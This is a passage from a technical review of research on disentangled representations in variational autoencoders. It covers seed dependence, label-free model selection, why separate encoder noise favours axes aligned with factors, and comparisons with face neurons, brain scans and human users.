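The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. Scores also varied widely among networks that used the same method and regularization strength but different random seeds. A network with a poor strength and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good strength and an unlucky seed.

To measure these effects, Locatello and colleagues tried to predict each disentanglement score from the method alone, then from the combination of method and strength. The method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average, and the combination explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the seed. These averages conceal large differences between datasets, as the means over the six scores show:

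| Dataset | Explained by method (%) | Explained by method and strength (%) | Left to the seed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-dSprites | 19 | 32 | 68 |
| Cars3D | 25 | 40 | 60 |
| dSprites | 34 | 60 | 40 |
| Shapes3D | 20 | 56 | 44 |
| Color-dSprites | 33 | 64 | 36 |
| Scream-dSprites | 63 | 77 | 23 |
| SmallNORB | 65 | 83 | 17 |

The method mattered most on SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites. Its share of the variance can be large because one method did especially well or because one did badly. AnnealedVAE did poorly on Scream-dSprites, which may account for part of the 63%. The percentages also depend on the range of strengths tested, and a wider range would probably have made strength look more important.

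Given these results, FactorVAE's advantage over β-VAE in Kim and Mnih's dSprites test may be real, but a user who trains one network of each kind could easily find that β-VAE scores higher. The results also make the original β-VAE scores harder to justify, because Higgins and colleagues had discarded the lower half of them.

### Choosing a network without labels

Seed dependence would be a minor problem if people could train 50 networks and pick out the best. But the standard disentanglement scores require labels, so Locatello and colleagues looked for ways to choose a network without labels.

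Locatello and colleagues found no general rule for setting the regularisation strength. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective and the total correlation, had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. A user therefore can't pick out a disentangled network by checking how well it trained.

The last option was to find a good setting on a dataset with labels and reuse it elsewhere. In each trial, the group took the networks from one random seed and chose the method and strength that scored highest on a random dataset and metric. Without training anything further, they then compared a network with that setting and a different seed against a randomly chosen network. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as the random network.

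| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Pure chance would give slightly more than 50%, because ties count as successes. Even when the settings were chosen using labels for the right dataset and the right metric, the randomly chosen network scored higher about a fifth of the time. When both the dataset and the metric changed, the advantage over random choice nearly disappeared. Settings did transfer well between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which contain the same shapes. In the larger 2020 version of the study by Locatello and colleagues, the success rate was 81.9% with the same dataset and metric and 52.7% with both changed.

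A small number of labels may solve the problem in practice. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello reports that imprecise labels for roughly 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to train and identify disentangled networks on seven datasets. 0.01% of dSprites is about 74 images, and 0.5% of Cars3D is about 88. This approach needs little labeling, but someone must already know which factors to label, so it gives up the aim of discovering unknown ones.

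### Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking

Researchers at DeepMind, including several who had worked on β-VAE, proposed a way to choose networks with no labels at all. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, assume that disentangled codes resemble one another while each entangled code is entangled in its own way. If so, a code that recurs across seeds is probably disentangled. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), works as follows:

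1. Train several networks with different seeds at each setting.
2. Pair each network with others that have the same setting.
3. For each pair, measure how closely every unit in one network matches every unit in the other, and convert the result into a score.
4. Give each network the median of its pair scores.

The matching ignores the order and sign of the units, because one network may represent size in its third unit and another in its seventh, with large and small reversed. It also ignores units that carry almost no information. Each remaining unit scores r²/S, where r is its strongest similarity to any unit in the other network and S is the sum of its similarities to all of them. The pair's score is the average of these unit scores across both networks.

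The code in the earlier example has one unit for head angle and one for skin brightness. If two networks both learn this code and similarity is measured by absolute correlation, each unit has a similarity of 1 to its counterpart and 0 to the other unit, so the pair scores 1. If one network's code is rotated by 45 degrees, every similarity is 0.71 and the pair scores 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. But if both networks learn the same rotated code, the pair still scores 1. UDR therefore works only if entangled networks learn different mixtures.

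Duan and colleagues justify this assumption by citing Rolínek and colleagues, who argued that a VAE's noise favours particular axes for a given dataset. UDR therefore depends on an inductive bias and doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. It also doesn't measure whether the recurring axes are the ones a person would choose. If age and gender are correlated in a set of photographs and every seed produces the same unit combining them, that unit will raise the UDR score.

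Duan and colleagues regard some of this freedom as an advantage. Colour can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a score based on labels penalises a network that learns a different description from the one used in the labels. UDR can score either description highly, provided that the networks being compared learn the same one.

They tested UDR on 5,400 networks that Locatello and colleagues had already trained, covering six methods and three datasets. On dSprites and Shapes3D, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four scores that use labels. The average rose to 0.60 when they compared networks across all settings instead of within one. The four scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, only slightly higher. In a test on dSprites, UDR's correlation with the BetaVAE score was already 0.51 with five comparisons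 per network, against 0.61 with 45.

UDR also predicted performance on two later tasks. Its correlation with the fairness of a classifier was 0.8, compared with an average of 0.72 for the labelled scores. In a reinforcement learning task, an agent using the highest-ranked network reached 90% success in about 66% fewer steps than one using the lowest-ranked. These results can help someone choose a network, but they don't show that disentanglement caused the improvement, because networks that agree across seeds may differ from the rest in other ways.

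Duan and colleagues describe several limits of UDR. It cannot find a single good network among many bad ones, because it has no similar network to compare the good one with. It doesn't penalise a network for leaving out factors, and networks that find fewer factors often score higher because they separate those factors more cleanly. It also assumes that each factor is a single continuous quantity, and that a unit's value rises or falls steadily with it. A pair of units that encodes an angle as a sine and cosine violates this assumption, and two networks trained from different seeds could look dissimilar because they encode the angle from different starting points.

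Locatello, Bauer and colleagues responded cautiously. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls UDR a heuristic based on stability and still describes unsupervised model selection as an open challenge. Their longer paper of the same year suggests that UDR may help to find stable settings. Other researchers adopted the idea, and *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) builds on it. The method usually involves training 5 to 50 networks per setting, which takes many times the computation of training one.

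### Why the encoder's means became more correlated

The study also found that stronger regularisation generally made the sampled codes less correlated but the encoder's means more correlated. Locatello and colleagues measured this by fitting a Gaussian to the codes of 10,000 images and calculating its total correlation. The main exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies to the means.

This seemed to count against the methods, since the codes that people use appeared to become more entangled as the penalty increased. Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, traced most of the effect to units that the network had shut down. They divided the units of the released networks into three groups: active units, which carry information to the decoder; passive units, which stay close to the prior; and units that are active for some images and passive for others. The active units were about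 equally disentangled in the means and in the samples. The passive units were uncorrelated with the others in the samples but highly correlated with them in the means.

*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* gives an example of how this can happen. The mean of one unit has a variance of 1, and the mean of a second unit is always exactly a tenth as large. The second mean hardly varies, but correlation ignores scale, so the two means are perfectly correlated and their total correlation is infinite. Sampling adds a little noise to the first unit and noise with a variance of 1 to the second, so the sampled values have a correlation of only about 0.1 and a total correlation of about 0.005 nats. Stronger regularisation shuts down more units, which creates more means that hardly vary but are correlated.

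The finding is therefore weaker evidence of entanglement than it first appeared. Bonheme and Grzes conclude that the means remain suitable for later tasks, but suggest removing passive units when the next model is sensitive to correlated inputs. However, in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) found that passive units gave small but consistent improvements in classification when the codes were rescaled, so removing them discards a little information about the image.

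### Learning from fewer examples

A common argument for disentanglement is that a later system should need fewer labelled examples if each factor already has its own unit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from the codes. They defined statistical efficiency as the accuracy after 100 examples divided by the accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher efficiency.

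One partial exception was Shapes3D, where higher MIG or DCI disentanglement scores went with more efficient learning when the classifier was a set of boosted decision trees. Another was that higher disentanglement scores went with higher accuracy on dSprites and its variants, and to some extent on Shapes3D. This second correlation was weak or absent on other datasets. The scores may also partly measure how much information a code contains, and more information would raise accuracy whether or not the factors are separate.

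The efficiency ratio can be misleading. A code that gives 30% accuracy with either number of examples has a perfect efficiency of 1, while a code that improves from 70% to 90% has an efficiency of only 0.78, even though it is more accurate in both cases. Similarly, some AnnealedVAE networks looked efficient on Scream-dSprites because their accuracy stayed low however many examples the classifier received.

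Locatello and colleagues warned against reading the negative result too broadly. Their networks had failed to disentangle reliably, so the experiment was a poor test of what a well-disentangled code could do, and networks trained with some labels might produce a different result. The task was also narrow, since classifiers only had to recover the factors themselves. By 2020, Locatello and colleagues could cite studies that found disentanglement useful for fairness, abstract visual reasoning and work with real robot data.

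## Why the learned axes match human factors, 2019–2021

A standard Gaussian prior is the same under every rotation of a VAE's code, yet β-VAEs often learn axes that people can name. By the impossibility theorem, something in the network and the data must account for this. Rolínek and colleagues proved that the training objective cannot account for it if the encoder's noise can take any form.

Rolínek and colleagues traced the preference to a simplification in the usual encoder design. The encoder outputs one standard deviation per latent unit, so it can add more noise to one unit than another but cannot correlate the noise in different units. They assume that people adopted this restriction mainly for computational convenience, which explains the "by accident" in their title, "Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)".

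### How separate noise favours some axes

Suppose that an image has only two pixels and two factors. Raising the first factor by one changes one pixel by 3, and raising the second factor by one changes the other pixel by 1. The decoder's gains are then 3 and 1. If each factor has its own latent unit, with noise variances σ₁² and σ₂², the noise adds an average squared error of

9σ₁² + σ₂².

Less noise would reduce this error but raise the KL term. When the variances are small, noise affects the KL term almost entirely through their product, so suppose the KL penalty keeps that product from falling below 0.0009. The error is then lowest when its two terms are equal, at σ₁ = 0.1 and σ₂ = 0.3, where it is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The factor with the larger effect on the image therefore gets the more precise unit.

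If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, raising either unit by one changes the pixels by 3/√2 and 1/√2, ignoring signs, for a total squared change of 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. The added error becomes 5σ₁² + 5σ₂². With the same product of variances, this error is smallest when both units have a variance of 0.03, which gives 0.30. Reducing it back to 0.18 would add about half a nat to the KL term.

In general, the lowest possible error is proportional to the product of the lengths of the decoder's columns. Each column lists how much each pixel changes when one unit's value rises by 1. The aligned decoder's columns have lengths 3 and 1, so their product is 3. The rotated decoder's columns both have length √5, so their product is 5. Rotation doesn't change the area of the parallelogram that the columns span, which is 3 here. The product of the lengths equals that area only when the columns are at right angles,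 and otherwise it is larger.

An encoder that could correlate its noise between units would avoid this penalty. It could rotate the noise together with the code, giving each unit a noise variance of 0.05 and the pair an absolute correlation of 0.8. The error would stay at 0.18 and the KL term would not change.

The preference also disappears if the gains are equal. With gains of 2 and 2, both columns have length 2 under every rotation, so the product of their lengths is always 4.

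### Active units, passive units and the theorem

Rolínek and colleagues extended the argument to nonlinear decoders by assuming that training has reached a "polarised regime". In this regime, every latent unit is either passive, with a distribution that stays at the prior whatever the input, or active, with a noise variance far below 1.

Passive units then add nothing to the KL term, and for active units σ² is negligible beside −ln σ². This leaves

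KL ≈ ½ Σ (μ² − ln σ² − 1),

summed over the active units. In β-VAEs trained on five datasets, this approximation came within 3% of the true KL term early in training and stayed there for at least the last 90% of it.

A nonlinear decoder has no single set of gains, but it is almost linear near any one code. Its Jacobian Jᵢ at the mean code of image i is a table of local gains, with a row for each pixel and a column for each unit. If ε is the encoder's noise, the added error is about E‖Jᵢε‖². The theorem considers the problem

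minimise Σᵢ ln E‖Jᵢε‖², with the total KL term held constant,

over the noise variances and the local rotation of the code at each image. Every local minimum of this problem is a global minimum, and at every minimum the columns of each Jᵢ are orthogonal. In other words, noise does the least damage when a small change in one active unit alters the image in a direction at right angles to the changes from all the other units. Two changes that affect entirely different pixels are always orthogonal in this sense.

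The theorem describes a pressure during training but does not predict where training will end. It holds the reconstructions from the mean codes fixed and covers only the error that noise adds. It also allows a different rotation for every image, which a real network may not be able to produce, and it includes a logarithm that the VAE objective lacks. Rolínek and colleagues proved that the result holds without the logarithm when each image is treated separately.

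### Letting the noise correlate

If this account is right, a β-VAE should lose its preferred axes when its encoder can correlate the noise across latent variables. Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE with such an encoder on dSprites and on artificial data, which they made by passing points from a square through a random nonlinear network. They measured disentanglement with a score that resembles MIG but uses prediction accuracy, where 1 is perfect. They also measured the distance to orthogonality, which is 0 when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal at every image.

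| Model | dSprites: score | dSprites: distance | Artificial data: score | Artificial data: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, separate noise | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Standard VAE, separate noise | 0.21 | 1.08 | – | – |
| β-VAE, correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 | – | 0.89 |

With correlated noise, the β-VAE was hardly more orthogonal on dSprites than a random decoder. Among β-VAEs that differed only in random seed and training length, the more orthogonal ones tended to score higher. The β-VAE's score of 0.33 was still low, and it varied considerably between runs.

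Later work supports the result. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) replaced the separate Gaussian noise of a β-VAE with a normalising flow, a network that can turn simple noise into a much wider range of distributions. They kept the rest of the model and the training procedure the same. Average MIG over ten seeds fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on Shapes3D.

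This experiment also bears on the 2018 explanation that low total correlation causes disentanglement. More flexible noise should help the codes match the independent prior, so scores should have risen if independence were the whole cause, but they fell. Simon and colleagues add that standalone normalising flows are also trained towards independent codes and generally don't disentangle. They conclude that a VAE needs both independence across the dataset and orthogonality around each image. Adding a flow may also make the network harder to train, which could explain part of the drop.

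*On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) derives a similar link between the noise and the Jacobian and notes that other restrictions on the noise would favour other structures. For example, letting the noise correlate within pairs of units but not between pairs should encourage orthogonality only between pairs. This might suit a factor such as rotation, which needs two units.

### What orthogonality leaves open

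The early derivations were approximate. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives an exact condition for the best Gaussian noise:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH].

Here Σ is the covariance of the encoder's noise, s² is the pixel noise that the decoder assumes, d(z) is the decoded image, and H contains the decoder's second derivatives, which describe its curvature. Separate noise means that Σ is diagonal, so the condition can hold only if the right side is also diagonal. JᵀJ is diagonal exactly when the columns of J are orthogonal.

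The condition applies only to an average over each image's distribution of codes, and the two terms in the bracket could also cancel. Allen suggests that this looseness may explain why VAEs disentangle inconsistently. It also offers a reason for β's effect, because a higher β widens each distribution and so applies the condition to more of the code space. On dSprites, MIG broadly rose with β when the noise was independent across latent dimensions, but showed no clear trend when the noise could be correlated. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both good disentanglement and sharp reconstructions.

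Allen also shows that orthogonality isn't sufficient for disentanglement, which he defines through independent factors. For example, a code could record a point on a sheet of paper by its distance from the centre and its angle. Moving outwards is always at right angles to moving around the centre, so the columns are orthogonal. But one degree of angle moves the point twice as far when the distance doubles, so the gain of one unit depends on the value of the other. Allen proves that disentanglement requires both orthogonal columns and gains that do not depend on other units. Separate noise encourages the second property only approximately.

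When two factors give equal gains, a linear β-VAE can learn any rotation of the axes, just as PCA can when two directions have equal variance. Rolínek and colleagues trained linear β-VAEs on points spread evenly over a square, and different restarts produced different rotations, with an average disentanglement score of 0.51. The score rose to 0.76 when they stretched one side by a factor of 1.2, and to 0.98 at 1.5.

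Position in dSprites is close to this case, since horizontal and vertical movement change the pixels by almost the same amount. Independence may determine which axes the model learns. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball whose positions are spread evenly over a field, where independence favours horizontal and vertical coordinates over distance and angle. Independence also rules out diagonal coordinates on a square. It can't determine the axes of a linear VAE, because rotation leaves the KL term unchanged, but a nonlinear VAE can reshape each coordinate to match the prior. This explanation for dSprites is a conjecture, and the experiments with correlated noise do not test it.

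### Changing the images but not the factors

Orthogonality alone doesn't determine which set of orthogonal directions a VAE learns. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, proved that under similar simplifying assumptions, a linear VAE learns the same directions as PCA. In a nonlinear VAE, the noise reaches only nearby codes, so the relevant variance is local, meaning how each image differs from those most like it.

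If so, faint changes to the images could redirect the axes without affecting the factors. Zietlow and colleagues made such changes to dSprites and Shapes3D as follows:

1. They trained β-VAEs with different random seeds on the original images and kept highly disentangled and highly entangled examples, as judged by MIG.
2. They trained another network to take an image's true factors and produce a faint pattern to add to that image. Its objective favoured patterns that made the changed image easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
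3. They added the patterns to the whole dataset and trained new models on the result.

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the patterns changed a pixel by at most 0.1 in dSprites and 0.175 in Shapes3D. Every image kept its factor values, and the dataset still contained every combination of them. As a control, the group added random noise of the same maximum size to the original images.

The comparison included two methods that use the order of images in time. SlowVAE is a VAE that assumes few factors change much from one image to the next. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) learns its code by training a classifier, rather than a VAE, to distinguish real sequences from shuffled ones. The table shows average MIG over ten seeds.

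| Method | dSprites: original | dSprites: pattern | dSprites: noise | Shapes3D: original | Shapes3D: pattern | Shapes3D: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

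On Shapes3D, the patterns reduced the scores of the VAE methods by 59% to 85%, while random noise did not lower them. The β-VAE's score fell to just above the 0.06 that an ordinary autoencoder scored on the original images. PCL's score did not fall, so the factors were still recoverable from the changed images. PCL's use of time can't fully explain this, because SlowVAE also uses time and lost three quarters of its score.

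The dSprites results are weaker evidence because random noise alone lowered most of the VAE scores, and it lowered FactorVAE's more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that dSprites images differ so little that noise hides the less visible factors, such as orientation.

Stronger regularisation restored some of the performance lost on the changed images, but mainly in networks with too few active units left to represent every factor.

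The experiment by Zietlow and colleagues shows that the match between latent units and human factors depends on how those factors change the pixels. A β-VAE gives wall colour its own unit in Shapes3D because the renderer makes wall colour a distinct source of local variance, and a slightly different renderer could break the match without changing any factor. They designed the patterns to make VAEs fail, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary photographs have the same effect. They also leave open whether real images have the structure that makes VAEs succeed.

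Even the original Shapes3D images allow a competing solution. Four entangled β-VAEs mixed wall colour and orientation across two units in a very similar way, with colour as the angle and orientation as the distance from the centre. This similarity is a problem for Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, which relies on entangled networks differing from one another.

### The role of the reconstruction loss

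The way a factor changes the pixels also determines whether a network can order the factor's values. Michlo and colleagues compare the problem to a chess piece that stands only in the centres of squares. No two positions overlap, so comparing images pixel by pixel doesn't show that adjacent squares are closer than distant ones.

XYSquares, a dataset built to make VAEs fail, follows this principle. Each image has a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide, and each square can take 8 horizontal and 8 vertical positions, spaced 8 pixels apart. Moving the red square to any other position therefore changes exactly 128 values in the red channel, whether it moves one step or seven. A person could easily name the six factors, but even Ada-GVAE, which gets extra help from pairs of images that share some factors, scored very poorly.

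Disentanglement scores improved as Michlo and colleagues reduced the steps between square positions from 8 pixels towards 1, so that neighbouring positions overlapped. They also restored disentanglement on the original XYSquares by adding a loss term that compared blurred versions of the image and its reconstruction. The blur averaged over a window 63 pixels wide, enough to make squares on opposite sides of the image overlap. They kept the ordinary loss as well because the decoder still had to draw sharp squares.

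Michlo and colleagues conclude that disentanglement comes mainly from the interaction of the data with the reconstruction loss, and that the KL term only makes this possible by forcing codes to overlap. That probably understates the role of the encoder. When Simon and colleagues changed the noise but kept the data and the reconstruction loss the same, scores still fell. Pixel distances also don't solve the problem of rotation, so separate noise is still needed to explain the choice of axes.

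The reconstruction loss also affects how precisely each unit encodes the image. VAEs for realistic images now often combine pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares features computed by another trained network, or an adversarial loss, which penalises images that a second network can recognise as generated. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues compared these losses on CelebA in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026), holding the KL term at one of four values from 20 to 140 nats. Squared pixel error concentrated precision in a few units. Giving more weight to either the perceptual or the adversarial loss spread precision more evenly, although the effect was small at 20 nats.

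Strano and colleagues explain that a few directions account for most of the pixel variance in photographs, so precision in those directions matters most when a VAE is trained on pixel error. Perceptual features ignore many pixel differences, which makes precision matter more equally across units. The study did not measure disentanglement, but earlier results suggest that a perceptual loss could affect it in two opposing ways. More even precision brings a VAE closer to equal gains, where separate noise favours no particular axes. But the loss could also bring the distances between images closer to the differences people notice, as blurring did for XYSquares.

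## Comparisons with face neurons and human users, 2021 onwards

Disentanglement scores usually compare a model's latent code with factors that a programmer chose. Photographs of faces don't come with a list of factors, and a renderer's settings may not match how a brain or a person divides up an image. From 2021, some researchers instead compared latent units with recordings from brains, and others asked people to use the units as controls.

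### Single neurons in macaques

The original β-VAE work was motivated by neuroscience but included no neural data. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared β-VAE with existing recordings from 159 neurons in two macaques. The neurons were in AM, a patch of the inferotemporal cortex that specialises in faces, and each responded at least about twice as strongly to faces as to other images.

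The monkeys viewed each of 2,100 face photographs three to five times, for 150 milliseconds at a time. The photographs were grey, frontal and evenly lit, without beards or strong expressions, so they lacked several factors that β-VAEs had learned from CelebA, such as head rotation and skin colour. Higgins and colleagues trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the same faces, with ten random seeds for each of 40 values of β between 0.5 and 20. They kept 51 networks from the top 15% on Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which uses no neural data.

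The measure of the match was the completeness score from DCI, with neurons in place of factors and lasso regression as the predictor. A neuron that depends on a single latent unit scores 1, and the average across neurons gives more weight to those with larger regression weights. The score doesn't fall if the units fail to predict a neuron at all, or if one unit predicts many neurons.

When Higgins and colleagues compared random subsets of 10 to 50 neurons with the full set of 159, even these subsets scored below 1 on this measure, because several neurons responded in similar ways. The β-VAEs scored about as high as the subsets, with no reliable difference (p = 0.43).

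The β-VAEs also scored higher than every other model tested (p < 0.01 in each case). These included PCA, ICA, an ordinary autoencoder, a standard VAE and a classifier that used the β-VAE's encoder to tell the 2,100 faces apart. Another was VGG-Face, a larger network trained to recognise 2,622 people from nearly a million photographs. The last was the active appearance model, which had previously given the best account of these neurons. This partly hand-built model describes faces using 80 landmarks and pixel brightness after each face is warped to an average shape.

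UDR and the neural score correlated at 0.96 across all 400 β-VAEs. The relationship also held among networks with the same β, so it doesn't only reflect the strength of the penalty. The architecture and images were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the neural match depends on how the network arranges its latent code.

The correlation also makes the comparison with other models less even, because Higgins and colleagues chose the β-VAEs by UDR but the standard VAEs and autoencoders by how well they met their training objectives. Since UDR closely predicts the neural score, this selection favoured β-VAEs that matched neurons. Choosing the standard VAEs by UDR too might have narrowed the gap.

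#### Rebuilding faces from a few cells

Higgins and colleagues then generated images from neurons' activity. They paired each latent unit with the neuron that matched it best, using no neuron twice. A linear regression predicted each unit's value from its neuron, and the β-VAE's decoder generated a face from the predicted values.

The test used 62 faces that the monkeys had seen but the networks had not. The β-VAE needed 12 neurons, compared with 27 for the standard VAE and 30 for the ordinary autoencoder. When 300 people ranked the pictures reconstructed from these neurons by their resemblance to the originals, the β-VAE and the standard VAE did not differ significantly, and both differed from the autoencoder. Part of each picture comes from the decoder, which had already learned what faces look like and could fill in details missing from the neural signals.

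The β-VAE's codes contained less information than most of the other models' codes. For about 10% of the neurons, a single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much of the variation in firing as all 50 units of the best active appearance model. But the full appearance model explained more of the population's activity than the full β-VAE code. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their few disentangled units cannot describe every way faces differ. They attribute this to the small training set, and report that training on a more suitable collection of faces at least doubled the number of disentangled units.

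### Brain scans in humans

Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, ran a similar comparison with functional MRI, which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. They used existing scans of four people who had each viewed about 8,000 faces once and 20 test faces 40 to 60 times. They chose the network with the highest UDR score from 480 β-VAEs and FactorVAEs trained on CelebA. It was a FactorVAE with 24 latent units.

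The two researchers named 16 of the units by watching traversals. Both supported 14 of the names, and the other two came from only one of them. The names included lighting, background, head rotation, hair, smiling and skin tone. The other eight units either changed several things at once or changed nothing that the researchers could name consistently.

A linear model then predicted each voxel's response from all 24 units. In two face-selective regions on the underside of the brain, the occipital face area and the fusiform face area, the FactorVAE did about as well as a standard VAE, and both outperformed VGG-Face at the group level. This result can't show whether the brain uses disentangled axes, because a linear model can combine units freely and would predict a voxel equally well from a rotated code.

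Soulos and Isik tested the axes more directly by predicting voxel responses from one unit at a time. Units for lighting and overall image tone predicted responses in the occipital area, which comes earlier in visual processing. Units for smiling, skin tone and background predicted responses in the fusiform area. Several units predicted responses in each region, so neither region matched a single factor.

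The model left several things unexplained:

- **A whole region.** Neither the FactorVAE nor its rivals consistently predicted the posterior superior temporal sulcus. Soulos and Isik suggest that this region responds mainly to moving faces, while the study used still ones.
- **Entangled units.** Some of the eight units without names predicted voxels in the face areas, and one did so significantly in the fusiform area. They also carried some information about whose face it was, although they added little to what the named units already provided.
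- **Fine detail.** No unit seemed to represent properties such as the size and relative position of the eyes, which earlier work had found in the face areas of primates.

A brain region can therefore respond to a feature that the model encodes but nobody can name. Researchers who kept only the units they could recognise would discard part of the match between the model and the brain.

### Inferring a learning objective from a match

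Higgins and colleagues conclude that the visual system may plausibly learn by optimising an objective like the β-VAE's, but there are several reasons for caution.

Soulos and Isik describe another network that learned to recover the settings of a 3D face renderer from labelled synthetic images. It matched primate face responses better than networks trained to recognise identity, and many of its labelled settings resembled the units that the FactorVAE had learned without labels. If training with and without labels can produce similar dimensions, we can't tell how a brain acquired those dimensions just by finding them there.

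Soulos and Isik point out that only a handful of the macaque neurons aligned closely with single units. The score gives little weight to neurons that the code cannot predict, so the average can be high even when the code leaves much of the population unexplained.

Interpretable features may also be easier to find in combinations of neurons than in single neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested this on an image classifier in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They measured the similarity among the five images that most excited each neuron, then did the same for directions that combined several neurons. The images for the combined directions were more alike, and this largely held in three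 sets of brain recordings too. The similarity measure was automatic and agreed only moderately with human judgements in the classifier's earlier layers, so it is indirect evidence about what people would recognise.

Higgins and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. When they created artificial neurons by randomly mixing the macaque responses, the β-VAE's score fell sharply, which suggests that the real neurons' axes are special. But each artificial neuron averaged all 159 real ones, so the experiment didn't test combinations of a few neurons, where Klindt and colleagues found their clearest features.

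### Reproducing an image with sliders

A model's latent code can resemble the brain's and still be unusable by people. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) devised a task to measure how well people understand latent units. Participants see two generated images and try to make the first match the second by moving sliders, one for each latent unit. The first image is redrawn immediately whenever a slider moves. Ross and colleagues expected people to do this faster and more reliably if they could work out what each slider meant.

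The researchers used three datasets: dSprites; MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits; and Sinelines, line charts of a sine wave added to a sloping line. On dSprites and Sinelines, which each have five known factors, they compared an ordinary autoencoder, a standard VAE and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. On MNIST, which has no list of true factors, they also tested InfoGAN, β-TCVAE and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE that used labels to give the digit its own control.

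Paid workers recruited online took part in the main experiments. Ninety people took part in the study of synthetic data, 15 for each combination of dataset and task, and each of them used all three models. Another 105 people worked with MNIST, 15 for each of seven models. Two smaller groups, of three and ten students, thought aloud as they worked.

A trial counted as complete when the two images agreed by 90%, or by 75% on MNIST. Participants could skip a trial after 30 seconds of activity, or 45 seconds on MNIST. Ross and colleagues recorded completion, response time, how far the sliders moved and how difficult participants rated the task from 1 to 7. They also added up the error over the whole attempt, so the total grew the longer someone stayed far from the target. The table shows averages for models with five units.

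| Dataset and model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Trials completed (%) | Difficulty | Error over time (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15 | 6.9 | 55.8 |
| dSprites: standard VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51 | 6.2 | 60.1 |
| dSprites: true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75 | 4.2 | 23.6 |
| Sinelines: autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34 | 5.9 | 163.5 |
| Sinelines: standard VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63 | 4.1 | 59.6 |
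| Sinelines: true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83 | 4.0 | 52.0 |
| MNIST: autoencoder | – | – | 38 | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| MNIST: standard VAE | – | – | 40 | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| MNIST: InfoGAN | – | – | 51 | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| MNIST: β-TCVAE | – | – | 62 | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| MNIST: semi-supervised β-TCVAE | – | – | 73 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

On the synthetic data, completion rates ranked the models in the same order as DCI disentanglement and MIG. The other measures agreed less well. The two standard VAEs had the same DCI score, but people found the dSprites VAE nearly as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE nearly as easy as the true factors. A student using the dSprites model found it confusing that two sliders moved the shape diagonally. Because each dataset had only three models, the matching rankings are weak evidence that the scores predict human performance in general.

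On MNIST, the differences were clearest between the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model. β-TCVAE had a better completion rate than the autoencoder and a lower median error (10.5 against 14.5), but a few extreme results made its average error slightly higher. Because Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, they set a strict significance threshold of p = 0.00011. The autoencoder and the semi-supervised model differed significantly in error at that threshold, but not in completion rate (p = 0.0006).

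They also excluded MNIST participants who completed no trials. This removed more people from the harder models, leaving 42% for an autoencoder with ten units and 88% for the semi-supervised model of the same size. The published averages therefore probably understate how much harder the autoencoders were.

#### Testing people on traversals

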